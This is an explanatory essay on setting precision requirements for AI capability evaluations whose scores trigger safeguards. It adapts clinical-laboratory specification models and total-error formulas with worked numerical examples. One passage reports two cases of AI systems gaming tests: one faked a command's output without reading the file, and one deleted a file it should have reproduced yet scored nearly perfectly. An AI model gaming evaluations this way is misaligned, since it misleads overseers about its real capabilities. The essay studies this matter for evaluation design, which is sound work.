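# How precise an AI capability evaluation must be when its score triggers safeguards

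## Scores, decision thresholds and measurement error

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Its score is usually the share of tasks the model solves. Some evaluations cover abilities that could cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks. For these, the developer may add safeguards or hold back the release if the score is at or above a set level, called the decision threshold (T). Scores contain measurement error, and the closer a model is to the threshold, the smaller the error needed to change the decision.

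Suppose a model solves 46% of a task suite, and its developer's policy requires safeguards at 50%. On that score alone, the developer could release the model without them. But anyone relying on the score would want to know how many tasks the suite contains, whether the model would score the same if tested again, and whether any of the tasks had leaked into its training data. They would also want to know about elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A score of 46% from 50 tasks and an afternoon of prompting is much weaker evidence that the model is below the threshold than the same score from 2,000 tasks and a month of work.

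Published scores often come without this information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that error bars were "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer tests of language models. The paper *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing such models, makes the same complaint.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines from the firm Pattern Labs, describes a capability threshold as the level at which an ability becomes dangerous. It recommends that experts agree on the threshold at the design stage, so that nobody disputes it once the results are in. Developers' frameworks contain thresholds of this general kind, including what Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls "enabling capability thresholds", beyond which a model could enable extreme harm if it were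 released without extra safeguards.

Even when everyone accepts the threshold T, the model's true score, meaning the score an error-free test would give, remains uncertain. The relevant gap, d, is between T and the true score. In the invented case, the observed score is 4 percentage points from T, but d is unknown, so we don't know which side of T the true score is on. A missed crossing occurs when the true score is above T but the observed score is below it, and a false alarm occurs when the reverse is true.

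### Bias and imprecision

Measurement science divides error into systematic and random parts. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. Random error varies unpredictably, and JCGM measures it from the average that an infinite number of repeats would give. Here, bias (b) is error that pushes repeated scores in the same direction, and imprecision (σ) is the random scatter of a score over repeats, stated as a standard error. An observed score is the true score plus b plus a random error whose typical size is σ.

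Averaging many repeats brings a score closer to the average of infinitely many repeats, but that average still includes the bias.

Suppose the model in the invented case has a true score of 52, which is 2 points above the threshold. A single run has an imprecision of 3 points, and each run independently repeats the whole evaluation with freshly drawn tasks, so averaging k runs divides the imprecision by the square root of k. The table gives the chance of a missed crossing, first for an unbiased evaluation and then for one where weak elicitation lowers every score by 6 points. The percentages are calculated from these invented inputs, assuming the scatter follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

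| Runs averaged | Imprecision σ (points) | Chance of a missed crossing, b = 0 | Chance of a missed crossing, b = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 25% | 91% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 9% | 99.6% |
| 9 | 1.0 | 2% | over 99.9% |

Without bias, extra runs make the correct decision more likely. With a bias of −6, the scores cluster around 46, on the wrong side of the threshold, so extra runs make the wrong decision more likely. A developer who saw nine runs agree closely on 46 would have good reason to trust the figure, but would wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold.

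Gekker and colleagues describe several biases that can raise or lower a safety evaluation's score. Testers often cut off internet access for good safety reasons, but real attackers usually have it, so the restriction can lower the score. Leaked tasks raise it. In one hacking exercise they recount, a model wrote out a command and its correct output without ever accessing the file in question, then submitted the answer and passed. In another case, an AI system was supposed to reproduce the contents of a file. It deleted the file, returned nothing, and received a nearly perfect score. Biases that lower the score are the dangerous ones when the concern is failing to detect that a model has crossed a threshold, and weak elicitation is the most obvious of these.

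According to the JCGM vocabulary, you can subtract a bias if you know its size. Finding its size requires a reference, such as a measurement standard with negligible uncertainty. AI evaluators have no obvious equivalent, because nobody can supply a model whose true capability is already known, so the bias b often remains a matter of judgement.

Attempts to reduce scatter can create bias. Miller warns against lowering a model's sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters its answers, just to steady the score. In one of his constructed examples, a true/false test, lowering the temperature to zero stops the answers from varying but also raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4, so the test no longer measures the same thing.

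### The standard error of a proportion

Imprecision, unlike bias, yields to a formula. Miller's starting point is to treat the tasks in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar tasks. The true score is the model's average over that population, and the observed score is an estimate of it from n tasks. If each task is simply passed or failed and the tasks are independent, then

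σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks that the model solves. The product p(1 − p) is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. It is largest at p = 0.5, where the outcome of a task is hardest to predict, and it shrinks towards zero as the model comes to fail or solve nearly everything.

At p = 0.5 and n = 100, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. At n = 400 it gives 2.5 points. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, so the number of tasks needed rises quickly with the precision required. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If an evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true score.

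These intervals are wide for the score of 46 (the arithmetic is again illustrative). With 100 tasks, the interval runs from about 36 to 56. With 400 tasks, it runs from about 41 to 51, which still includes the threshold of 50. The suite would need roughly 600 tasks for the interval to exclude the threshold. These figures all assume that b is zero.

Thresholds need not be near the middle of the scale. In a running example, Gekker and colleagues set one at a 10% success rate for code that moves through a network and does damage. At p = 0.1 and n = 100, the standard error is 3 points, down from 5 at p = 0.5, but it is still nearly a third of the 10-point threshold.

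The simple calculation assumes that questions are independent, which may not hold when several concern the same passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading-comprehension test of this type, using Anthropic models. The standard error was 0.44 points under the simple calculation and 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping.

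Evaluators who want a steadier score often run the same tasks again, which takes less work than writing new ones. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from which tasks happened to be in the suite and a part that comes from the model's inconsistency on any given task. Rerunning shrinks only the second part. In his worked example, the model's chance of solving each task is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. Answering every task twice then cuts the variance by a third, answering four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. For a 100-task suite, four answers per task would reduce the standard error from 5 points to about 3.5, and further repeats could never bring it below about 2.9. Running 400 tasks once each gives 2.5, so on these assumptions adding 300 new tasks reduces the standard error more than any number of reruns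 of the original 100.

Whether the choice of tasks counts as error depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, and the agency explains the distinction in its announcement, *New Report*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions, and its confidence intervals are wider because the selection of questions adds uncertainty. A safeguard threshold exists because of what a model might do outside the test, so generalized accuracy seems the better target, and σ should then include the uncertainty from task selection. Rerunning the test enough times would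 be sufficient only if the policy concerned 50% of these 100 tasks specifically.

### Why laboratories are a useful model

None of this determines how small b and σ need to be. Clinical laboratories have worked on a similar question for decades. A laboratory measures a substance in a patient's blood, and a clinician compares the result with a decision limit to decide whether to treat. The patient's true concentration corresponds to the model's true score, the decision limit to T, and starting treatment to adding safeguards.

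The errors also have the same structure. Clinicians monitor parathyroid hormone in dialysis patients, and laboratories measure it with several assays that disagree. *Setting analytical performance specifications based on outcome studies*, by Horvath, Bossuyt and colleagues, reports a study in which the number of patients who met the treatment target differed by 16% depending on the assay. Harmonising the assays would have changed clinical management for about one fifth of the patients. The disagreement came from bias close to a decision limit, which repeating the same assay on the same patient would not have revealed.

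Laboratories respond with an analytical performance specification. Horvath and colleagues define this as a set of criteria that state quantitatively how good a test's analytical performance must be for its results to bring patients the best possible health outcomes. In practice, it is a numerical limit on bias, imprecision or both. A laboratory can check whether it meets such a limit, but it could not check whether it had followed an instruction to be as accurate as possible.

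Whether a measurement is precise enough depends on how its result will be used. *Defining analytical performance specifications* (Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues, 2015), the consensus statement from a conference in Milan, names three grounds for setting such specifications and uses blood glucose as an example. Glucose measurement may warrant one specification in critical care and another for people with type 1 diabetes who monitor themselves at home.

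Gekker and colleagues reach a similar principle for AI. They hold that designers must identify the decision that depends on an evaluation before they build it, because that decision affects every other choice. They do not set a limit on error, and they deliberately leave settings such as the number of runs outside their guidance. Extending their principle to a numerical specification for AI scores is an inference from laboratory medicine.

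### Many patients, few models

The analogy weakens in two places, and both affect the kind of specification that would suit AI.

Laboratory studies often express the harm from measurement error as a misclassification rate, the share of decisions that fall on the wrong side of the threshold because of that error. Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 patients a year and misclassifies 2% of them. Then 200 people get the wrong decision, and the profession can debate whether that is tolerable. The rate is kept down by the many patients whose results are so far from the threshold that a modest error doesn't change the decision. An AI developer, however, may have only one model near a given threshold in a year. Even the analysis that NIST describes, which compared frontier models on three common benchmarks, included only 22 models. An average over a hypothetical population of models is little reassurance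 about the one awaiting release. The developer needs to know the chance of a wrong decision for that model, given how far its score is from the threshold.

The other difference is how much harm the errors do. Gekker and colleagues write that an evaluation that fails to identify a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with significant risk, while one that is too strict brings needless constraints, lost benefits and, in time, lost trust in the evaluation. They don't quantify either harm. Errors in medicine are also unequal, since a missed heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary second blood test, but the harm from one wrong result falls mainly on one patient. A missed threshold crossing could give a great many users a dangerous ability at once, so it may do far more harm than a false alarm.

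The right response to a score of 46 depends on how much worse the developer judges a missed crossing to be than a false alarm. Suppose the developer judges it ten times as bad. Safeguards are then worth adding if the chance that the model's true score exceeds the threshold of 50 is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the score is unbiased and every true score was equally plausible beforehand, a 46 from 100 tasks leaves about a 21% chance that the true score exceeds 50, so the developer should add safeguards. A 46 from 400 tasks leaves about a 5% chance, so the developer can go without them. But if weak elicitation had lowered the score by 6 points, the best estimate of the true score would be 52, and safeguards would be warranted with either number of tasks.

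## The Milan consensus: three grounds for setting a precision requirement

Laboratory specialists argued for decades about how accurate a test must be. One early proposal allowed an error of a quarter of the range found in healthy people. Others relied on clinicians' opinions, or on how much a substance naturally varies in the body. In 1999, a conference in Stockholm arranged the competing approaches in five levels, from most to least preferred:

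1. the effect of measurement error on patients in a particular clinical setting
2. its effect on clinical decisions in general, estimated from biological variation or clinicians' opinions
3. recommendations from professional bodies
4. limits that regulators or quality-assessment schemes impose
5. the precision that laboratories currently achieve

A laboratory would use the highest level that suited its purpose and had evidence behind it.

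The scheme proved awkward to apply. After ten years, two of the Stockholm organisers reviewed progress and called for a simpler scheme that also covered steps outside the measurement itself, such as collecting the sample (Panteghini, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2017, *Strategies to define performance specifications in laboratory medicine*). The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM) responded at its Milan conference in November 2014 by cutting the five levels to three.

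Professional recommendations no longer count as a separate ground. *Applying the Milan models to setting analytical performance specifications* (Jones, Bell and colleagues, 2024) points out that they always rest, directly or indirectly, on one of the three remaining grounds. The same presumably holds for AI, where a developer that copied another's limit on error would still need to know what justified it.

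### The three models

In the Milan statement, Sandberg and colleagues call the three grounds Models 1, 2 and 3. A "model" here is a way of justifying a limit on error, not an AI system.

Model 1 bases the precision requirement on how measurement error affects clinical outcomes. A direct study (model 1a) compares the health of patients whose laboratories use tests of different quality. An indirect study (model 1b) estimates how often measurement error would change a patient's classification or treatment, for example by simulation or decision analysis, and infers the effect on health from that. Sandberg and colleagues see model 1's advantage as its focus on outcomes that matter to patients and society. But it is useful only when the links from test to decision to outcome are straightforward and strong. The results may also depend on the test method, the patients, the healthcare setting and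 the quality of measurement at the time of the study.

Panteghini and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. In a major diabetes trial, patients with poorly controlled blood sugar had values above 64 units (millimoles per mole), and those with good control had values below 53. A patient with a true value of 58.5 is midway between the two groups, and a laboratory might place this patient in either one if the error could exceed 5.5 units in either direction. The largest acceptable error is therefore 5.5 units, or 9.4% of the true value. This limit depends only on the distance between the two clinical categories, not on the quality of existing HbA1c tests.

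Model 2 compares measurement error with biological variation. The level of a substance in a healthy person's blood fluctuates around a set point, and to detect those fluctuations a laboratory needs a test whose own scatter is small compared with them. A common rule caps imprecision at half the fluctuation within one person. At that cap, measurement error adds about 12% to the variation a clinician sees. Sandberg, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical performance specifications based on biological variation data*, concede that the cap is arbitrary and suspect that its originators chose one half because it is a "nice and easy" number.

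Model 2 suits most substances, and EFLM's database has pooled estimates of biological variation for 185 of them. The Milan statement warns laboratories to check that the data are relevant and valid, including whether the people studied were in a steady state, how far apart the samples were taken and whether anyone fell ill in between. Another weakness is that model 2 has no direct link to how the test is used, so the limit would be the same whether a wrong result led to an extra appointment or an unnecessary operation.

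Model 3 bases its limit on the state of the art, which can mean either the best performance technically achievable or the performance that a certain percentage of laboratories reach. Jones and colleagues mention 80% as a possible figure. The data are readily available, but Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that what laboratories can achieve may have no relationship to what patients need. If even the best laboratories fall short of a limit derived from model 1 or 2, the statement's remedy is better technology.

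### Matching tests to models

The Milan statement recommended a list assigning tests to models, and an EFLM group proposed one in *Criteria for assigning laboratory measurands to models for analytical performance specifications* (Ceriotti, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues, 2017). To qualify for model 1, a test should have a central role in managing a specific disease or clinical situation, agreed decision limits, and results that can directly change the patient's treatment. HbA1c meets these conditions because doctors use defined limits to diagnose diabetes and monitor its treatment.

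If a test lacks such a role, the group asks whether the substance is in a steady state. It assigns urate in blood plasma to model 2 because the kidneys keep the level steady when diet or the body's own production changes. It assigns sodium in urine to model 3 because the body varies how much sodium it excretes to keep the level in the blood stable. Urate in urine also falls under model 3, so the same substance can fall under different models depending on the fluid.

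The choice of model also depends on what the test is for. Ceriotti and colleagues assign haemoglobin to model 1 when doctors compare it with fixed limits to diagnose anaemia or decide on a transfusion. Model 2 can apply when doctors are only following a patient's haemoglobin over time.

The group assigned tests to models by their role, without reviewing the outcome studies or biological data for each one, so a listed test may lack the necessary research. For example, thyroid-stimulating hormone appears under model 1, even though the group knew of no clinical trial on how the quality of the test affects the use of treatment guidelines. In its flow chart, the group moves tests without outcome data to another model "temporarily" and tells researchers to produce the data.

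### Ranking the models or combining them

Specialists have disagreed about whether the three models form a ranking, and the Milan statement supports both readings. In it, Sandberg and colleagues call the scheme a "simplified hierarchy" and favor using the highest model possible, but they also note that the models rest on different principles and that each suits some tests better than others. In 2017, Panteghini and colleagues wrote that the models "do not necessarily constitute a hierarchy", although four of that paper's six authors had also written the Milan statement.

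The disagreement affects what a laboratory should do when it has no outcome studies. If the models form a ranking, the laboratory can move down to biological variation and consider the matter settled. If each test belongs to a particular model, biological variation is only a stopgap and the missing studies remain a problem. Ceriotti and colleagues take the second view. Both camps treat model 3 as a fallback.

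Jones and colleagues instead propose examining the evidence from all three models, even when a test clearly belongs to one, because each can expose a mistake in the others.

They illustrate this with sodium. Doctors treating a patient whose blood sodium is too high try to lower it by no more than about 0.3% an hour, since a faster fall can cause the brain to swell. The protocol that Jones and colleagues cite calls for a test every six hours. Suppose new research showed that hourly tests would improve outcomes. Current sodium tests have an average imprecision of 0.5%, so they could not reliably detect a change of 0.3%. The requirement set using model 1 would then be unachievable according to model 3.

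Biological variation can also show that a requirement is pointlessly strict. Triglycerides, a type of blood fat, vary by 19.7% within one person, while measurement in one country's laboratories adds less than 3.5%. Independent sources of variation combine as squares, so the total is at most √(19.7² + 3.5²), or about 20.0%. A perfect test would only lower it to 19.7%. Jones and colleagues would therefore distrust any outcome study that called for a more precise triglyceride test. A doctor who needs a steadier figure would do better to average several samples.

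They derive two "boundary conditions" from cases like these. A test need not be more precise than biological variation warrants, and a limit on imprecision for routine use should be achievable with current technology. Stricter limits can still serve as goals for manufacturers. When a test has several uses that a laboratory can't clearly separate, Jones and colleagues suggest applying the strictest of the limits.

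### The move towards model 1b

*Moving to practice with the application of Milan model 1b-based analytical performance* (Panteghini, 2025) reports that specialists now consider direct outcome studies very difficult and costly, and that expert groups have met to agree on how to apply model 1b instead. These groups raised three issues: how much misclassification is clinically acceptable, how the patient population and the course of care affect the choice of threshold, and what the test is for.

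A 2025 workshop in Prague dealt only with model 1b. Horvath, Sandberg and colleagues published the experts' presentations in 2026 as *Model 1b analytical performance specifications*. They note that debate continues over the best way to set specifications and over which model suits which test. This is difficult partly because so many groups use the specifications. Regulators check new devices against them before sale, laboratories use them for quality control, and hospitals and insurers consult them when deciding what to buy. More than a decade after Milan, specialists broadly accept the three models but have not agreed on how to turn model 1b into numbers.

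### What the models would mean for AI

None of these authors discusses AI evaluations, so applying their models to AI is an inference from laboratory medicine.

For model 1, the outcome is the consequence of a wrong safeguard decision. Studying this directly would require developers to release similar AI models after evaluations of differing quality and count the resulting harm. No responsible developer would do this, and too few AI models come near a threshold for the comparison to reveal much. An analyst can instead study it indirectly by assuming a true score, adding realistic bias and scatter, calculating how often the observed score falls on the wrong side of the threshold, and considering how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

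Under model 2, the counterpart of biological variation would be the spread of true scores between AI models, or between checkpoints, which are versions of one AI model saved at different stages of training. Under model 3, the limit would be the best precision that evaluators achieve.

These three approaches can give very different limits on imprecision for the same evaluation. Suppose again that a developer must add safeguards at a score of 50 and will accept at most a 5% chance of missing an AI model whose true score is 54. The table shows the largest imprecision each approach would permit, the number of independent tasks needed to achieve it, and the resulting chance of a missed crossing. The inputs are invented, and the calculations assume normally distributed error and no bias. For model 2, they use the laboratory rule that limits imprecision to half the spread, measured here as the standard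 deviation.

| Basis for the limit | Largest σ (points) | Tasks needed | Chance of a missed crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1b: at most a 5% chance of missing a true score of 54 | 2.4 | about 420 | 5% |
| Model 2: AI models with true scores of 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70 | 11.9 | about 18 | 37% |
| Model 2: AI models with true scores of 46, 50 and 54 | 2.0 | about 620 | 2% |
| Model 3: the best evaluator achieves 3 points | 3.0 | about 280 | 9% |

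The two rows for model 2 concern the same threshold and decision, and differ only in which AI models the analyst chose to compare. Including a few weak ones widens the spread so much that an evaluation with 18 tasks would pass, even though it would miss a dangerous AI model more than a third of the time.

Variation between checkpoints can't replace biological variation in model 2. Biological variation is useful because a healthy person's level keeps returning to a set point, so next month's sample will probably resemble this month's. Successive checkpoints have no set point, because developers train an AI model to become more capable and later checkpoints will usually score higher. The spread between them therefore reflects how fast the AI model is improving. Under model 2, faster improvement would justify a less precise evaluation, just when the developer had fewer chances to notice that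 a threshold was close. If a finished AI model's weights and the tools around it stay fixed, its true score doesn't vary at all. Model 2 limits imprecision to half the variation, so it would then require a perfect measurement.

Model 2 is better suited to a research team that uses the same evaluation to check whether this month's checkpoint is better than last month's, with no safeguard depending on the answer. Scatter then matters only relative to the improvement the team hopes to detect. Haemoglobin similarly has one model for diagnosis and another for monitoring. If the developer also uses the score to decide on safeguards, the advice from Jones and colleagues would be to apply the stricter limit.

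Model 3 is practical because a developer could adopt it without deciding how much risk is acceptable. The developer would still need to know what precision other evaluators achieve, which public reports may not reveal. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM, and concluded that some aspects of reporting "remain relatively neglected". Laboratories have external schemes that send the same sample to many participants and compare the results. An AI equivalent would need several evaluators to test the same AI model independently. Even then, close agreement would not rule out a bias that all the evaluators shared.

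The more serious objection is that the best available precision may not be good enough. In the invented case, a developer that matched the best evaluator would miss 9% of AI models with a true score of 54, nearly twice the rate it had said it would accept. If all evaluators were equally imprecise, they would all meet the requirement under model 3.

For the same reason, the second boundary condition from Jones and colleagues does not apply well to AI. A hospital has to treat its patients with the tests that exist, so a limit that no test can meet is little use in routine work. But if no evaluation is precise enough to show that an AI model is below the threshold, the developer can add the safeguards anyway or delay the release until it has a better evaluation. The developer could use a limit that nobody can yet meet to decide when to take either step.

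### Why model 1b fits best

A score that triggers safeguards meets the main conditions that Ceriotti and colleagues set for model 1. It is central to a specific decision, it has an agreed decision limit, and it directly changes what the developer does. The fit is weaker when the score is only one piece of evidence among several. An error in the score would then change the decision less often, and an analyst would have to include the other evidence in the simulation.

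The condition that the links be straightforward and strong is harder to meet. The link from score to decision can be as strong as the developer's policy makes it, but the link from decision to harm is much less certain, since nobody has a record of what usually follows when a developer wrongly releases a dangerous AI model without safeguards. Model 1b can therefore give the chance of a wrong decision, but not yet the amount of harm that decision would cause.

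This is a weakness, though medicine shares some of it. Ceriotti and colleagues point out that a simulation only counts false positives and false negatives. People still have to judge how much each kind of mistake matters, clinically and economically, and that judgement determines the specification. AI developers would have to make the same kind of judgement with less evidence. Models 2 and 3 don't remove the need for it. They produce a limit that doesn't account for how bad a missed crossing would be, so anyone who adopts that limit accepts some rate of missed crossings without having chosen it.

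The issues Panteghini lists also apply to AI. Someone has to set the acceptable chance of a missed crossing, and a developer that wants to release its product has an interest in setting it high. The mix of patients in a clinic corresponds to what the developer believes about its AI model before testing it. If earlier versions scored 15, a new score of 46 deserves more suspicion than if they had scored 44. Intended use matters too. A score that only prompts further testing can have a larger error than one that allows a developer to skip safeguards, because later tests can correct the error.

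Bias needs separate treatment. Model 1 works best when a measurement is standardised, so that a decision limit means the same thing whichever method a laboratory uses. AI evaluations lack this standardisation, since 50% on one task suite may represent a very different ability from 50% on another. Ceriotti and colleagues say model 1 can still work for less standardised tests if the analyst considers relative bias, the difference between one method and another. For AI, the natural comparison is with the evaluation that experts had in mind when they chose the threshold. If the developer later changes the tasks, tools or prompts, it can run the old and new versions on the same AI model and measure how much the score changes. This would not reveal a bias that both versions share, such as weak elicitation.

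## Total allowable error: combining bias and imprecision in one limit

A performance specification can set separate limits for bias and imprecision, or one limit for their combined effect on a single result. Laboratories call the single limit total allowable error. Oosterhuis and Sandberg (2015), in *Proposal for the modification of the conventional model for establishing performance specifications*, define it as the amount of error that is "medically, administratively, or legally acceptable", so the limit may come from a regulator as well as from patients' needs. With a single limit, a laboratory that has little bias can tolerate more imprecision. Specialists have argued for years about how to calculate the limit, and some would abandon it.

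### From Tonks to Westgard

Efforts to set numerical limits on error go back at least to *A study of the accuracy and precision of clinical chemistry determinations* (Tonks, 1963), which examined 170 Canadian laboratories. Tonks proposed that error should not exceed a quarter of the reference range, the span of values in healthy people. If blood sodium in healthy people runs from 135 to 145 units, the largest allowable error is 2.5 units. *Analytical performance specifications in clinical chemistry* (Oosterhuis, 2017) describes the choice of a quarter as empirical.

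Later in the decade, Barnett surveyed physicians about how they used test results and worked out how much scatter was medically acceptable. Westgard and Westgard (2013) point out in *Total Analytic Error* that Barnett's limit covers only imprecision, unlike Tonks's, which covers all errors. Cotlove and coauthors then objected to using the reference range because it already includes the measurement error of the laboratories that established it. A less precise test would therefore produce a wider range and a looser limit. They compared imprecision with biological variation instead, but their formula had no term for bias.

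In 1974, Westgard, Carey and Wold combined bias and random error. Analytical laboratories had traditionally repeated each measurement, which averaged out much of the scatter and left bias as the main concern. Medical laboratories usually measured a sample once, so the result contained both bias and random error, and the physician reading it could not separate them. Westgard and his colleagues argued that the distinction made little difference to the patient, who "must live with the error" whatever its source.

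### How the formula works

A method meets the limit if

|b| + 1.65σ ≤ total allowable error

where |b| is the size of the bias, whatever its direction. The 1.65 comes from the normal distribution, in which 5% of results fall more than 1.65 standard deviations below the centre and another 5% fall more than 1.65 above it. If a method reads low by b, the centre of its results is b below the true value, and 5% of results are more than |b| + 1.65σ too low. A method that meets the formula therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit in the direction of its bias.

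Bias pulls results away from the limit on the opposite side, so errors beyond that limit are rarer. An unbiased method that only just meets the requirement has a 5% chance of an error beyond the limit on each side, or 10% in total. Someone who cares about both sides would use a multiplier of 1.96, which Westgard and Westgard round to 2.

HbA1c illustrates the formula with a limit based on clinical decisions. Panteghini and colleagues allow an error of ±5.5 units, or 9.4%, for a patient at 58.5, midway between good and poor blood-sugar control. If a laboratory's method reads 2 units too high, 3.5 units remain for random error, and σ can be at most 3.5/1.65, or about 2.1 units. With an unbiased method, σ could be 5.5/1.96, or about 2.8 units. The divisor is 1.96 because random error could move a patient at the midpoint into either category. The limit prevents misclassification only for a patient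 at the midpoint; if someone's true value is 55, a reading just over 2 units too low crosses the boundary at 53.

Other bodies have set tighter limits for the same test. In *The use of error and uncertainty methods in the medical laboratory*, Oosterhuis, Bayat and colleagues cite separate goals of 2% for bias and 3% for imprecision, and a total error limit of 6% that the College of American Pathologists uses to grade laboratories. A few years earlier, Westgard and Westgard gave the college's limit as 7%. A laboratory exactly at both separate goals would have a total error of 2 + 1.65 × 3, or 6.95%, which meets the 7% limit but not the 6% one.

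A laboratory that only just meets the formula has no room for its instrument to drift. Westgard and coauthors later recommended fitting four, five or even six standard deviations into the allowance that remains after bias. An HbA1c method with a bias of 1% and an imprecision of 1.5% fits exactly four within a 7% limit. Its bias could grow by about 3.5 percentage points before 5% of its results exceeded the limit, so the laboratory would have a chance to detect the problem first through routine checks.

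### Limits from biological variation

Few tests have decision categories as clear as those for HbA1c, so laboratories usually derive the total from biological variation. They need two figures, each a percentage of the average level: the within-person variation (CV_I) and the between-person variation (CV_G), which is the spread of set points across people. The usual limits are

imprecision ≤ 0.5 × CV_I

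bias ≤ 0.25 × √(CV_I² + CV_G²)

The first is the familiar cap at half the within-person fluctuation. The bias limit came from a 1988 proposal by Gowans and coauthors, who wanted laboratories across a region to share reference ranges. *Combination of analytical quality specifications based on biological within- and between-subject variation* (Hyltoft Petersen, Fraser and colleagues) explains that international guidelines called for at least 120 healthy people to establish a range. With that many people, each end of the range is uncertain by about a quarter of the total biological variation, the square root in the formula. Gowans and coauthors let bias be as large as this sampling uncertainty because the profession already accepted it.

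A bias of this size makes more healthy people's results look abnormal. A reference range covers the middle 95% of healthy people, so 2.5% are above its upper limit, which is 1.96 standard deviations above the average. If the test reads high by 0.25 standard deviations, the 4.4% of healthy people whose true values are more than 1.71 standard deviations above the average will exceed the limit. Gowans and coauthors accepted a similar share, 4.6%, according to Sandberg and colleagues.

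In 1993, Fraser and Hyltoft Petersen added the two limits to obtain a total:

total allowable error = 1.65 × (0.5 × CV_I) + 0.25 × √(CV_I² + CV_G²)

They intended it for external quality schemes, where a laboratory measures a circulated sample once and the organiser compares the result with a target value. Laboratories later used it much more widely. For calcium in blood, the European database gives a CV_I of 1.8% and a CV_G of 2.7%. These values give an imprecision limit of 0.9%, a bias limit of 0.8% and a total of 2.3%.

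### The case against the sum

Oosterhuis and colleagues, an EFLM task group, report the main criticism, which is that the sum of the two limits has no theoretical basis. The bias limit assumes that there is no imprecision, and the imprecision limit assumes that there is no bias. A laboratory with both errors meets neither assumption, so adding the limits allows too much error.

Calcium shows how much this matters. The last column of the table is calculated from the database's variation figures, assuming normal distributions and a reference range with no measurement error.

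| Calcium method | Bias | Imprecision | Bias + 1.65 × imprecision | Healthy people above the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Bias at its separate limit, no scatter | 0.8% | 0 | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Both at their separate limits | 0.8% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Whole total used for scatter | 0 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Whole total used for bias | 2.3% | 0 | 2.3% | 10.5% |

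A laboratory at the separate limits for bias and imprecision exceeds the 4.4% only slightly. The problem is bigger when the total is the only limit, because a laboratory could then have a bias of 2.3%, nearly three times the separate limit for bias, and flag more than four times as many healthy people as an error-free test would. The last three methods have the same total error but very different effects on patients.

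The task group also criticizes the formula for mixing purposes. Its bias term comes from diagnosis, where a physician compares a patient with a reference range, while its imprecision term comes from monitoring one patient over time. Fraser, who helped devise the formula, told Sandberg and colleagues that he now considers total allowable error "outdated". One of his concerns is that between-person variation depends on the population, so the allowable bias changes with the people researchers happened to study.

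Official bodies also disagree about how large the total allowable error should be. Westgard, Bayat and Westgard (2018), in *Analytical Sigma metrics*, defend the total-error approach but show that limits for chloride range from 1.5%, derived from biological variation, to 8% in German guidelines. They attribute part of the spread to the consequences of failure, since schemes that penalise laboratories tend to set looser limits than schemes that only educate them.

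### A curve instead of a straight line

Under the formula |b| + 1.65σ, bias and imprecision trade off along a straight line. Each extra unit of σ costs 1.65 units of bias. Gowans and coauthors had instead proposed a curve, which Hyltoft Petersen and colleagues write as

b = 2.21s − 1.96√(s² + σ²)

where s is the total biological variation among healthy people and b is the largest allowable bias for a given σ. The first term is the highest acceptable position for the upper end of the healthy range, 1.96s plus the extra 0.25s. The second is where biological variation and measurement scatter together already put it. Bias can use up whatever distance is left.

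The allowable bias is 0.25s if there is no scatter, and the scatter σ can reach about 0.52s if there is no bias. The limit is curved because the standard deviations of scatter and biological variation add as squares, so a little scatter hardly widens the distribution. A laboratory whose σ is half the maximum gives up only about a quarter of its allowable bias, whereas it would give up half if the limit were straight.

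In a curved model, the total allowable error varies with the mix of bias and imprecision. For the enzyme creatine kinase, Oosterhuis and colleagues compare a conventional total of 30% with a curved model whose total ranges from 7.5%, when there is no imprecision, to 18.8%. They caution that the two are hard to compare because the curved model is only for monitoring.

The straight line is a better fit for an AI score that triggers safeguards. The curve bends because healthy people differ from one another and from day to day. A finished AI model tested under fixed conditions has one true score, so only b and σ separate the observed score from it. Oosterhuis and colleagues say the straight line is valid only when bias and imprecision alone determine the distribution of results, as they do here.

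The objection to adding two maxima doesn't apply either, as long as the total comes from the decision. In the HbA1c example, the total of 5.5 units came from the clinical categories, and the formula only determines which combinations of bias and scatter fit within that total.

### Total error or measurement uncertainty?

Metrologists, who study measurement itself, have a more basic objection. They hold that a laboratory should correct a known bias, for instance by recalibrating its instrument, and not leave room for it in the limit. The correction is never exact, so its own uncertainty joins the random scatter:

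u = √(u_scatter² + u_correction²)

The result, u, is the measurement uncertainty. Laboratories usually double it to obtain an interval with about 95% coverage.

Sandberg and colleagues quote the chemist Anders Kallner's comparison of total error and measurement uncertainty. Total error describes an interval around the true value that will probably contain a measured result, while measurement uncertainty describes an interval around the measured result that probably contains the true value. A physician has only the test result, and a developer has only the score of 46, so measurement uncertainty is closer to what both want to know.

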